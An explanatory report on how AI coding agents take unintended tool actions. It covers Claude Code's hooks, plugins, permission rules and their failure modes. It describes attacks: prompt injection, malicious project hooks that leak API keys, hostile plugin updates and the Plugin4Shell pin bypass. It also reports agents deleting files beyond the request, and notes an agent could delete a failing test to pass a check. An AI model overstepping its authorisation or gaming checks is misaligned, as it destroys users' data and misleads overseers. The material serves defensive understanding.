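# Unintended tool actions by AI agents: hooks, plugins, injected instructions and tool-selection errors

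## How an agent's text becomes an action

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task by using tools. They run commands, edit files, query databases and hand parts of a job to other agents. A tool action is unintended if neither the user nor the agent's designer (whoever built or configured it) asked for or authorised its effect. For example, a coding agent might delete a folder its user meant to keep. Unintended actions have several causes, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an agent works.

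A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or run a command, and it retains nothing between replies. A second program, the harness, gives the model its input, reads its reply, and carries out any actions specified in the reply. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which studied the source code of eleven such programs, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a harness includes the tools, the memory, the permission limits, the sandboxes (closed-off environments for running code) and the loop that connects them.

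### The loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The steps below follow that description but list the permission check as a separate step.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the designer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the definitions of the available tools, the user's request, and the record of the session so far.
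2. The model replies with ordinary text, with one or more tool calls, or with both. A tool call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments.
3. The harness checks each call against its permission settings.
4. The harness runs the calls that pass and adds their output to the context.
5. The cycle starts again. It ends when the model produces a reply with no tool call in it, and the user receives that reply as the answer.

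Other products work similarly. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a nearly identical loop in a framework that accepts models from several companies. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has about a hundred lines of code and gives the model one tool, a command line.

The model receives only a tool's definition, not its code. The definition contains a name, a plain-language description, and a schema that lists the arguments and their types. The Orchestral framework generates the schema from the programmer's function, so a vague comment in the code can become the vague description that the model uses to choose a tool.

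The context is one growing text record that contains the user's messages, file contents, web pages and command output. When the record approaches the model's limit, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. A user might therefore still be relying on an instruction such as "leave the release folder alone" after it has been dropped from the context.

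### One request, followed through

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to "clear out the old build files". The project has a `build/` folder of compiler output, which the compiler can regenerate in a minute, and a `release/` folder that holds the only copies of the packages the team shipped to customers. The harness offers a tool named `shell` with the description "Runs a command in the project folder and returns its output". Its only argument is the command.

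The model first calls `shell` to list the project's contents. The harness runs the listing and adds the folder names and dates to the context. The model's next reply contains this call, in simplified form:

```
{
  "tool": "shell",
  "arguments": { "command": "rm -r build/" }
}
```

On Unix systems, `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything inside it. When an agent writes this command, nothing is deleted until the harness parses the text and acts on it. If the agent's reply is cut off, an argument can look valid while part of it is missing. A command meant for one subfolder could lose its last few characters and name the parent folder instead. For this reason Pi, one of the eleven harnesses in the source-code study, does not run any tool call from a reply that hit the length limit.

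The harness then checks whether the call is permitted. In Claude Code, as Anthropic defines it, a permission rule allows a call, denies it, or has the harness ask the user, based on the tool's name and a pattern in its arguments. The harness checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A broader setting, the permission mode, determines how the harness handles calls that match no rule. In one mode, the harness asks the user before each edit or command. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Individual and team subscribers now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as if it were the tool's output, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not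 proceed.

If the call passes, the command runs with the developer's own authority. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command the user could. Claude Code takes snapshots of files before it edits them so that a user can rewind a bad edit, but rewinding does not generally reverse what a shell command did to a file. A mistaken `rm` is therefore harder to repair than a mistaken edit. Some harnesses have no check at this point. Pi, for example, runs its built-in tools unconditionally. The reason given in its documentation is that users would easily mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary.

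Here the command succeeds, the harness returns an empty result, and the model writes that it has removed `build/`. The loop ends.

### What else attaches to the loop

Few people run an agent with only its built-in tools. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) sorts common extensions by who decides to run each one.

| Extension | What it adds | Who decides that it runs |
|---|---|---|
| MCP server | Tools that reach outside services and data | The model, by calling one of the tools |
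| Skill | Instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts | The model, on the strength of the skill's description, or the user, by name |
| Subagent | Another instance of a model, with its own context and tools | The model or the user, by delegating |
| Hook | A command or other handler tied to an event | The harness |
| Plugin | A package that can contain any of the above | The user installs it, and each part then follows its own row |

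MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools such as databases and issue trackers. An MCP server adds tool definitions to the model's context and carries out the model's calls to those tools. Skills also add text to the context. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) distinguishes MCP, which gives the agent access to a database, from a skill, which holds the procedure for using it properly. The harness at first shows the model only each skill's name and description, and the full instructions enter the context once the model selects the skill.

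The main agent, often called the orchestrator, gives a subagent part of the work. In Claude Code, the subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, does not see the orchestrator's exchanges with the user, and returns only its final answer. This keeps the main context short, but it also removes evidence about what the user wanted from the subagent's context. The orchestrator's instruction takes the place of the user's message there, so, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, any task it contains looks fully authorised.

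A hook is a rule in the harness that runs a handler when a given event occurs, such as when a session starts, just before a tool call runs, or after a tool returns. A matcher can limit the rule to certain tools. A team might use a hook to reformat each file after an edit or to block deletions in a protected folder. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks* compares the feature in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had adopted Claude Code's names for hook events almost word for word.

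A plugin delivers several of these at once. According to *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026), the user usually registers a marketplace, which is a catalogue of plugins, and then installs a plugin from it. Someone who installs a plugin for one skill may also add hooks that the harness will run from then on.

### Three origins

Unintended actions fall into three groups by who or what made the decision. A model "decides" only in the sense that its output names one call rather than another, but that is enough to distinguish the groups.

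Sometimes the harness runs a command that was not in the model's output. For example, the developer's project might contain a hook that runs a synchronisation script after every shell command. The model deletes `build/`, as asked, and the harness then runs the script, which removes the same folder from a shared server where colleagues were testing its contents.

In other cases the model makes the call, but outside text influences it. For example, while looking for old files, the model opens a text file that came with a downloaded library. The file contains an instruction, planted by a stranger, to send the project's settings to an outside address, and the model issues a call that does so. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as though the user had written it.

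The model can also make a mistake on its own. The listing shows that nothing in `release/` has changed for a year, so the model takes "old" to include that folder too and deletes both folders.

Anthropic uses a finer division in its threat model for auto mode, with four reasons for a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Prompt injection involves outside text, while the other three involve only the model's own decisions. The list omits commands that the harness starts by itself, which is reasonable for a system that judges the model's tool calls, but it means the list is not complete.

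The gap matters because the remedies differ. Even if a model never misread a request and ignored every planted instruction, the synchronisation script would still run. Hooks in Claude Code execute outside the context window, so the model may not be told that one has fired, and somebody has to inspect the configuration to prevent the accident. A better model helps prevent the deletion of `release/`, and a clearer request or a confirmation prompt might too. To guard against planted text, the designer can also limit what the agent can send out after it reads a stranger's file.

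Hooks are also useful as safeguards because they run independently of the model. Destefanis observes that a model may read, defer or skip an instruction in a skill, however firm the wording, whereas a hook on the right event runs whatever the model decides. A hook could therefore have protected `release/` from the model, although it was also a hook that wiped the shared server.

In practice, an action can originate in both the harness and a model's output. Claude Code lets a hook's handler be a prompt to another model or a subagent, so the harness starts the handler, but a model's output determines what happens next. A hook can also return text, and according to Anthropic, the harness inserts that text into the model's context. If the text then leads to a bad tool call, an investigator has to explain both why the hook ran and why the model made the call.

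### Intended by whom

The word "intended" can refer to the user's request, the designer's policy, or the permissions that the harness enforces. These often conflict. If the developer once approved every `rm` command to save time, deleting `release/` is permitted even though nobody asked for it. If the developer asks the agent to delete `release/` but company policy requires keeping every shipped package, the deletion violates the policy but is not an unintended action in the sense given above, because the user wanted it. A permission rule can also work as written and still fail its purpose. For example, if a rule blocks `rm`, the model can write a short script that deletes the folder another way, and no rule covers the script.

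Permissions say the least about intention, since they record only what the harness will let through. The request says more, but someone has to interpret it. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, offer a formal version for harmless requests. Let *A* be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An operation *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ *A*, and *op* either changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones.

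The second condition excludes harmless reading and plans that the agent never carried out. Most of the difficulty is in *A* and the word "implicitly". The developer never asked for a listing of the project, but any sensible reading of the request includes one. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even when it serves the user's goal. This strict rule is meant for cases like one at Anthropic, where an agent asked to "clean up old branches" listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the local ones. The rule catches such actions, but it also stops some steps that the user would readily have approved.

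A completed task is poor evidence that the agent stayed within *A*. Qu and colleagues gave agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files: two pieces of trash, two project documents, and a backup file with the only copy of a system's production credentials. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. The check for success passed because the trash was gone. *SNARE* (2026) points out more generally that any intermediate tool call can exceed what the user authorised while the task still counts as complete. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) classes such extra steps as neither malicious nor policy violations in the traditional sense, which helps explain why security tools built around attackers and forbidden operations miss them. If an agent deleted `release/` along with `build/`, a log of only permissions and task completion would show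 nothing unusual.

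## How hooks fire, and how honest configuration goes wrong

The synchronisation script that wiped the shared server was a hook, and its author presumably meant well. A hook can cause trouble without an attacker. One wrong character in a pattern can make it run on the wrong call, or never run at all. This section uses Claude Code to explain why, because Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes in detail how that harness determines whether to run a hook and how it handles the hook's output.

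A hook's configuration has three levels: an event, a matcher under it, and one or more handlers under the matcher. Claude Code has more than thirty events. Some occur once per session, some once per turn, and some at every tool call.

### A hook that blocks recursive deletion

The reference's example is a small guard against `rm -rf`, a form of `rm -r` that never asks for confirmation. The guard is attached to the `PreToolUse` event, which occurs after the model writes a tool call and before the harness runs it. Suppose the model proposes `rm -rf /tmp/build`.

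1. **Event.** `PreToolUse` fires. Claude Code prepares a record in JSON, a structured text format, with the tool's name, its arguments and some facts about the session.
2. **Matcher.** The matcher is `Bash`, the name of the shell tool, so it matches.
3. **Condition.** The handler has an optional `if` condition, `Bash(rm *)`, which covers shell commands that start with `rm`. This one does, so Claude Code starts the guard script. For `npm test` it would not have started the script at all.
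4. **Handler.** The script reads the record, finds the text `rm -rf` in the command, and prints the decision `deny` with a reason.
5. **Decision.** Claude Code cancels the call and shows the model the reason.

If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have started, found no reason to block it and exited without output. Exiting without output does not approve the call, which still goes through the normal permission check.

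The guard misses some recursive deletions. The agent in the earlier example wrote `rm -r build/`, without the `f`. That command passes the condition in step 3, but the script does not block it because it searches for the exact text `rm -rf`. It would not have blocked `rm -r release/` either.

### What a hook can run and what it can change

Claude Code has five types of handler.

| Type | What Claude Code does | Default time limit |
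|---|---|---|
| Command | Runs a shell command or a program | 600 seconds |
| HTTP | Sends the record to a web address | 600 seconds |
| MCP tool | Calls a tool on a configured MCP server | 600 seconds |
| Prompt | Puts one yes-or-no question to a Claude model | 30 seconds |
| Agent (experimental) | Starts a subagent that can read and search files for up to 50 turns | 60 seconds |

Some events accept only some of these types, and a few have shorter limits. A command hook runs with the user's full permissions, just as the agent's own commands do.

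A `PreToolUse` hook can return one of four decisions. `deny` cancels the call, `ask` sends it to the user, and `allow` skips the permission prompt. The fourth, `defer`, pauses the call so that a surrounding program can resume it later, and it works only in non-interactive runs. If several hooks return different decisions, the strictest one applies, in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. An `allow` does not override the permission rules, so a call that matches a deny rule stays blocked.

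The hook can also rewrite the call's arguments. The returned arguments replace the whole set, so a hook that returns only the changed argument drops all the others. After the call, a `PostToolUse` hook can replace the output that the model sees. By then the tool has already run, so replacing the output doesn't undo any file writes or deletions. Anthropic warns that if the replacement removes error details, the model may proceed on a false assumption.

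Other hooks add text to the context, or make the model continue when it is about to finish. A `PermissionRequest` hook answers a permission prompt on the user's behalf and can also save a new permission rule, which makes it easy to approve more than intended. Suppose a developer tired of confirming one `rm` command writes a hook that approves it and saves an allow rule. If the rule names the shell tool but leaves out the command, it covers every shell command. If the hook saves the rule to the developer's personal settings, the rule applies in every project.

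### Matchers that match nothing, or too much

Claude Code reads a matcher in one of two ways, depending on its characters. If the matcher contains only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens, spaces, commas and vertical bars, Claude Code treats it as an exact name or a list of exact names. Any other character turns it into a regular expression, a pattern that succeeds if it occurs anywhere in the tool's name. (An empty matcher, or a lone asterisk, matches everything.)

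| Matcher | What its author probably wanted | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp__memory` | Every tool on the MCP server `memory` | Nothing |
| `mcp__memory__.*` | The same | Every tool on that server |
| `mcp__db__.*`, where a plugin supplies the server `db` | Every tool on that server | None of its tools |
| `Edit.*` | The tool `Edit` | `Edit` and `NotebookEdit` |
| `Bash`, on Windows without Git Bash | Every shell command | Nothing, because the shell tool there is `PowerShell` |

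The mistake in the first row is easy to make. MCP tool names have the form `mcp__server__tool`. The bare server name contains only plain characters, so Claude Code looks for a tool with exactly that name and finds none.

The pattern in the third row worked until the server was moved into a plugin. When a server comes with a plugin, Claude Code adds the plugin's name to the names of the server's tools, so `mcp__db__query` becomes `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_db__query`. A team that packages its database server as a plugin, perhaps just to make it easier to install, would disable its own guard on database writes, although the guard would still appear in the menu of configured hooks.

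A matcher that is too broad does the most damage on a hook that grants permission. Anthropic gives an example of a hook that automatically approves one harmless prompt, the request to leave planning mode. With an empty matcher or `.*`, the same hook would approve every prompt, including those for file writes and shell commands. Writing `^Edit$` instead of `Edit.*` prevents the accidental match in the fourth row.

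A filter can also be set on an event that does not support it. Claude Code silently ignores a matcher on such an event, so the hook fires every time the event occurs. But a hook with an `if` condition never runs on an event that does not concern a tool call.

### Right matcher, wrong route

Hooks of this kind are attached to specific tools, but the same effect can often happen through another tool or without one. A guard on `Edit` and `Write` does not fire when the agent changes a file with a shell command. Anthropic suggests scanning the project's files once per turn, or also matching the shell tool and listing what has changed. Both methods detect the change after it has been made. A guard on `Read` does not fire when the user mentions a file with an `@` sign, because Claude Code inserts the contents without a tool call. The documentation recommends a permission rule that denies reading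 any file the agent should never see in this way.

On Windows, file paths reach the hook with backslashes, so a script that protects a source folder by looking for `/src/` never finds a match, and the edit goes ahead.

Shell commands are even harder to match, because one line can contain several commands or use one command's output to build another. To evaluate an `if` condition, Claude Code splits the line and checks each part, so `Bash(git *)` matches `npm test && git push`. It also checks commands inside `$(...)`, which the shell runs first. If it cannot determine what a line would run, it runs the hook anyway.

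That default is sensible for a guard, since the script can check the command again and an unnecessary run causes only a brief delay. It is less sensible for a hook that takes an action, such as announcing a release in the company chat whenever the agent pushes code. A team might give that hook the condition `Bash(git push *)`. According to the reference, a pattern that specifies more than the command's name also triggers on any line that contains `$(...)`. If the agent runs `echo $(date)` to print the date, the hook will announce a release that didn't happen.

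### When the handler breaks

A command hook reports its result partly through an exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. By Unix convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure, but Claude Code treats the codes differently. On 0, it reads whatever decision the hook printed. On 2, it blocks the call, even if the hook printed `allow`. On any other code, it shows an error notice and, in most cases, lets the call proceed. A programmer who follows convention and exits with 1 to mean "no" has therefore written a hook that never blocks anything, unless it also prints a valid decision.

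The same typo in a hook's path can have opposite effects depending on the script's language. If Node can't find the script, it exits with 1 and every command goes through. Python exits with 2, so the hook would block every command it matches, which is more annoying but much easier to notice.

Hooks that depend on a server can fail to block a call. If the server stops responding, the agent waits up to ten minutes before Claude Code cancels the hook and sends the call on to the permission check. An HTTP hook cannot block a call with a status code alone, so if a policy service returns 403 (forbidden), Claude Code treats the response as an error and the call proceeds. To block the call, the service must return a success status and put the refusal in the response body. A hook that calls an MCP tool also lets the action continue if the MCP server is not connected.

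Since version 2.1.295, setting `onFailure` to `"block"` on a command or HTTP hook makes Claude Code block the action if the handler cannot start, exits with an unexpected code, times out or returns invalid output. MCP tool hooks do not have this setting.

It helps only when Claude Code can detect the failure, and the deletion guard can fail undetected. The script uses a small program, `jq`, to extract the command from the record. If `jq` is missing, the script is left with an empty text, finds no `rm -rf` in it, and exits with 0, just as it would after checking a command it allows.

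Stray output can have the same result. If a user's shell prints a greeting at startup and it comes before the hook's JSON, Claude Code treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the `deny` in it. Plain text does not count as a failure, so `onFailure` does nothing here either. Claude Code can also miss the verdict if a hook leaves its check to a background process, because it stops reading soon after the hook's own process exits.

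None of these faults is visible in the configuration, so the practical test is to ask the agent for a harmless call that the guard should block and check whether the call is blocked. For `onFailure`, Anthropic suggests leaving the script out and asking the agent to run `ls`, which only lists files. If the setting works, Claude Code blocks the command.

### Several hooks, several agents

Claude Code combines the hooks in the user's settings, the project's settings and the organisation's managed settings with those from enabled plugins. If two settings files define the same handler, it runs once, but a plugin's copy counts as a separate hook. If a project already has a hook that logs each edit, installing a plugin with the same hook could therefore produce two log entries per edit.

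Turning hooks off is also less simple than it seems. There is a setting that disables all of them, but none for a single hook, which has to come out of the configuration altogether. The project's value for that setting takes precedence over the user's. A developer who has turned hooks off in their personal settings can find them running again in a project whose settings turn them on. (Hooks that a stranger has put into a project are a separate problem.)

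All the hooks that match an event run in parallel, and a refusal from one does not stop the others. Anthropic illustrates this with two hooks on the shell tool, one that logs each command and one that blocks `rm -rf`. When the agent tries to delete a folder, the blocking hook stops it, but the logging hook still logs the command. Someone who later read only the log might think the folder was gone. A hook that shut down a test server to prepare for each deletion could do more harm, because it would shut the server down even when the other hook blocked the deletion.

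Hooks from settings files and plugins also fire on tool calls made by subagents. The record identifies the subagent, but a script written for one agent probably doesn't check it. Suppose an orchestrator hands the clean-up of a large project to four subagents. The synchronisation hook then runs after every shell command any of them runs, and may copy the project to the shared server while another subagent is halfway through a change.

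Hooks can also fire later or more often than people expect. A hook defined in a skill stays active for the rest of the session by default, even after the skill's task is over. Despite its name, `UserPromptSubmit` also fires when a scheduled task starts, a background subagent reports back, or another session sends a message. A hook that used this event to record the user's requests would also record prompts the user never typed.

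Some systems need hooks that cover every agent. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, describe EvoTrias, a plugin in which coding agents repeatedly rewrite a program to improve its benchmark score. The agents should not see how the scoring works, because they might then write programs that do well on the test and little else. A hook runs before every tool call, denies file reads of the evaluator's source code and other tasks' results, and limits the shell to the evaluator command.

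That last rule avoids the deletion guard's main weakness, which is that it looks for one forbidden command and misses its variants. Whoever writes a rule naming the only permitted command doesn't have to anticipate variants. Such a short list is practical for a narrow job like EvoTrias's, but a general coding agent needs too many different commands. Besides using hooks, Ai and colleagues prohibit the agent from reading the evaluator in their prompts and, where the benchmark allows it, run the evaluator as a separate service.

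EvoTrias also uses hooks for bookkeeping. Only a hook may write to the list of running tasks, and it does so when the harness reports that a subagent has started or stopped. The schedule therefore doesn't rely on an agent's account of which tasks are running.

### Text that hooks add to the context

Claude Code wraps the text that a hook returns for the model in a marked "system reminder". The user does not see this text as a chat message, so a decision by the model that made sense given the text can puzzle the user.

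Anthropic advises writing the text that a hook adds to the model's context as a statement of fact, such as "The deployment target is production." Text phrased as a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection, and the model then shows the text to the user instead of treating it as context. A team could therefore write a reasonable rule in capital letters and have the model report it as suspicious.

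The opposite confusion, in which the model mistakes a hook's text for a user's request, is partly by design. In non-interactive runs, a session-start hook can supply the first user message. When a hook keeps the model from stopping, the model receives the hook's reason as its next instruction. In both cases, the text may come from a configuration file that someone wrote months earlier for a different purpose.

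In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier distinguishes more carefully between hook text and the user's own words. A hook can attach a note for the classifier to a tool's result. If the hook comes from a settings file, plugin or skill, the classifier treats the note as unverified and checks any claim of user approval against the user's own messages. It can give more weight to notes from an application that embeds Claude Code, because the application may be passing on something the user said.

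Hook text can also go out of date. When a user resumes a session, Claude Code mostly replays the saved text instead of running the hook again, although session-start hooks do run again. If a hook noted on Tuesday that commands were going to the test database, the model reads the same note when the session resumes on Thursday, even if commands now go to the live database. If hook text is longer than 10,000 characters, Claude Code gives the model a preview of at most 2,000 characters and the path of a file with the rest, but doesn't ask it to read the file. The model could easily miss a warning at the end of a long list of project rules.

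### Stop hooks that loop

A `Stop` hook fires when the model finishes responding, and it can prevent the turn from ending. Teams use it to enforce conditions such as "all tests must pass". If one of the tests needs a network connection that the agent doesn't have, the condition can never be met, and the hook makes the model continue each time it tries to finish.

Claude Code overrides the hook after eight continuations in a row, but the count restarts whenever the model calls a tool. A model that reruns the tests after each refusal would never reach the limit. Each round takes time and money, and also gives the model another chance to do something nobody asked for, such as deleting the failing test.

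The hook's author can prevent this. The record's `stop_hook_active` field is true when the agent is already continuing because of a stop hook, and a script can check it and let the agent stop. If the handler is a prompt to a model, the model's response can mark the condition as impossible to meet, which ends the turn.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if the action proceeds when the check breaks, and fails closed if the action stops. Most hooks in Claude Code fail open by default, but some fail closed. If an application registers its own function as a `PreToolUse` hook, a timeout blocks the tool call. A hook on a model change also blocks the change if it times out.

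On Windows without Git Bash, a command hook written for the shell can block the tool call if the hook fails. Once someone installs Git for Windows, the same hook lets the call through when it fails, unless its author has set `onFailure`. So a team could lose a safeguard by installing an unrelated program.

When a guard fails open, whatever it was meant to prevent can happen, and people may act less carefully because they believe it is working. Claude Code shows an error notice in the transcript for the failures it detects, but in an unattended run there may be nobody to read it. Anthropic tells people who set up a policy hook to watch for the notice the first time the hook runs.

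Failing closed interrupts work when a hook breaks. A mistyped path in a shell guard's configuration stops every shell command, and if all of a company's agents depend on one policy server, an outage stops them all. Someone with a deadline and a broken hook may well use the setting that turns off all hooks, including those that were working.

Whether a hook should fail open or closed depends on what it is for. A hook that formats code can fail open, since the worst outcome is untidy code. For a hook that guards against deletion, failing closed seems clearly better, because a blocked `rm` delays work by a few minutes, while a mistaken one could destroy the only copies of the packages in `release/`. If a `Stop` hook failed closed, a broken script would send the model back to work even though the model can't repair the script, so Claude Code ignores `onFailure` for `Stop` hooks.

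All of this may differ in other harnesses. Codex uses nearly the same event names as Claude Code, but the two may respond differently when a handler crashes. Anyone moving a guard from one to the other can check by deliberately breaking it and seeing what the new harness does.

For limits that must always hold, Anthropic advises using the permission system instead of a hook. The harness applies deny rules itself, so they don't depend on a hook script being present or a server responding in time, and they hold whatever any hook returns. But they are no better than hooks at recognizing a forbidden action in another form. A rule against `rm`, for example, doesn't cover a script that deletes files.

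Hooks remain useful for decisions that a fixed rule cannot express. For example, a permission rule can forbid deleting `release/` altogether, but only a hook could check whether its packages have a backup and allow the deletion if they do.

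## Hooks and plugins that carry someone else's commands

The harness runs hooks automatically and with the user's permissions, so a stranger who gets a hook into someone's configuration can run commands on that person's machine without influencing the model.

Someone else's commands can run because a project came with hooks in its settings, because an update added hooks to a plugin the user already had, or because a plugin's code changed even though a marketplace had pinned it to one reviewed version. In each case, the user agreed to something, such as opening a folder or installing a plugin, but not to the command itself.

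### Hooks in a cloned project

Claude Code reads some of its settings, including hooks, from a file inside the project folder. This is convenient for teams, because everyone who clones the project (copies it from a server) gets the same hooks. But anyone who can change the project's files can add a hook to that file, and it will run on their colleagues' machines.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe testing this for the security company Check Point. They gave a project a hook that opened the calculator when a session started, then ran Claude Code in that folder as a newcomer would. A dialog warned them about the files and that Claude Code might execute some "with your permission". They accepted, and the calculator opened immediately. They had expected another prompt first, since Claude Code asked for confirmation whenever the model tried to run a shell command.

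The same settings file allowed two other attacks. A project can list MCP servers, and Claude Code runs a command to start each one. By the time Donenfeld and Vanunu looked at these, Anthropic had rewritten the dialog to mention such commands. But the project's own settings could approve its servers in advance, and the calculator then opened on top of the dialog before anyone could answer it. A project could also redirect Claude Code's traffic to an address of the attacker's choice. Claude Code contacted that address before the user answered the dialog, and each request contained the user's API key, the secret that identifies a paying customer. With the key, an attacker could read and delete files that the victim's whole team kept in a shared workspace.

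| Flaw | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Published as | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project hooks ran without a prompt of their own | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6 | The dialog gives a clearer warning |
| A project could approve its own MCP servers | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536 | No server starts before the user approves it |
| A project could redirect traffic and obtain the API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code sends nothing until the user accepts the dialog |

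Check Point published all three on 25 February 2026, after the last fix. (CVE numbers identify security flaws in a public catalogue. In Check Point's timeline, CVE-2025-59536 goes with the MCP flaw, and the hook flaw has only the GitHub advisory listed in the first row.)

The fixes for the MCP and API-key flaws make Claude Code wait for the user's answer. The fix for hooks is weaker because it only improves the warning. A user who accepts the dialog still accepts all of the project's hooks at once and has to open the settings file to find out what they do. Anthropic told Check Point that it was working on finer controls.

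Few people are likely to open that file. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers tend to see configuration as project data rather than something that runs, so they review it less carefully than code. An attacker could add a hook to an otherwise useful pull request (a proposed change to a project), and a reviewer who checked only the program code would approve the hook along with the rest. The researchers recommend inspecting the configuration folders before opening an unfamiliar project and reviewing changes to them as strictly as changes to code.

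### Updates to a plugin the user already trusts

When an update adds a hook to a plugin, the user may not see a dialog. Suppose a developer installs a plugin that helps write release notes. Version 1.0 contains only one skill. Some weeks later, the publisher's account releases version 1.1, which adds a hook that runs at the start of every session. The plugin's name and publisher haven't changed, so the developer has no reason to look at it again.

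In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) installed a harmless test plugin in Claude Code and then published an update with three new hooks. Claude Code loaded all three without notifying the user or asking for approval. The user had consented to the original plugin, and the harness applied that consent to whatever the plugin later contained.

This route does not require a software bug. In Li and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can publish new versions of a plugin and control its description and hooks, but cannot force anyone to install it, plant text for the model to read, or exploit a flaw in the harness.

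Red Hat's (2026) guidance on Claude Code plug-ins describes the same problem from the user's side. A skill can invoke a command that calls a script, which can then contact an MCP server, even though the user agreed only to the install. Red Hat also warns that rerunning an install fetches whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, so a single malicious commit reaches everyone who installs while it is there.

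A hook gained this way can harm the machine directly or mislead the model. Li and colleagues give an example of each. In the first, a plugin for security audits has a hook that fires when the model starts an audit and copies passwords and keys from the environment, the variables that programs on the machine share. The user receives an ordinary audit report. In the second, a scan of source code finds serious vulnerabilities, but a hook that runs after the tool call replaces the result with a clean one. The model reasonably concludes from the text in its context that the code is safe, and tells the user so.

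The false scan result would be hard to investigate from the conversation alone, because the model called the right tool and reported the output it received. Only a comparison with the scanner's original output would reveal that something had altered the output before it reached the model.

### A pinned plugin that changed anyway

Marketplaces can protect users from unreviewed changes by pinning each plugin to a specific version. A marketplace's catalogue lists where to fetch each plugin, often a Git repository. Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, identifies each snapshot, or commit, by a hash, a string of 40 characters. If the catalogue specifies a hash, the agent should install exactly that snapshot, even if the developer later changes the repository.

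AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that pins did not work reliably in four widely used agents. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit from Git, but none checked that they had received it. They could receive other code because a Git branch, which is a named line of development, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git selects the branch when a name fits both. The owner of a plugin's repository could use this to deliver different code while the agent reported a normal installation at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw involving another ambiguous name.

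To fix this, the agent has to check which commit it has after fetching the code and stop if it isn't the pinned one. Constantin estimates that this takes one line of code.

An attacker needs control of the plugin's repository, but the attack works even if the marketplace is honest. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) says a repository can end up in an attacker's control when its author turns malicious, a maintainer's account is stolen, or the repository changes hands. AIR considers such takeovers realistic and cites its earlier research on 925 skills whose repositories had been taken over, affecting 134,000 agents. Those figures cover skills, and AIR sells protection against this kind of attack, so they are at best a rough guide to how many pinned plugins were at risk.

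AIR calls the flaw "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default and repeat the faulty step each time. However, the swapped code reaches an installed plugin only when the marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, so the marketplace has to accept an update from the repository that the attacker controls.

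GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers accept them. GitHub cited its rule in response to the disclosure, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, and the researchers replied that Copilot can also install plugins from other hosts. Restricting a marketplace to GitHub would exclude hosts that the agents officially support, and it would not help with Gemini CLI's variant.

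AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told the four vendors in June. Their responses differed widely. On 27 September, Digital Matters compared the researchers' account with the vendors' pages.

| Agent | Status | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes do not mention the fix. Anthropic confirmed it to the researchers on 17 June |
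| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists a change to verify plugin checkouts. The researchers confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about checking the fetched commit |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product |

Google directs users of Gemini CLI to Antigravity, a newer agent without this pinning system. Existing copies of Gemini CLI remain vulnerable. Claude Code version 2.1.179 patches the flaw, but nothing in its release notes showed that the update was urgent. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Nine days later, Digital Matters found neither in the pages it checked.

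The Plugin4Shell flaw looks well established, since OpenAI's changelog entry describes exactly the missing check. AIR also presents it as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, which seems overstated because Donenfeld and Vanunu had described poisoned project settings as a supply-chain attack seven months earlier.

A working pin guarantees only that the user gets the code the marketplace approved. If a reviewer approves version 1.1 of the release-notes plugin with its new hook, a patched agent will install that version correctly, and the developer still won't know about the hook. If a catalogue doesn't use pins, an attacker doesn't need the Git trick.

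### How often hostile hooks succeed

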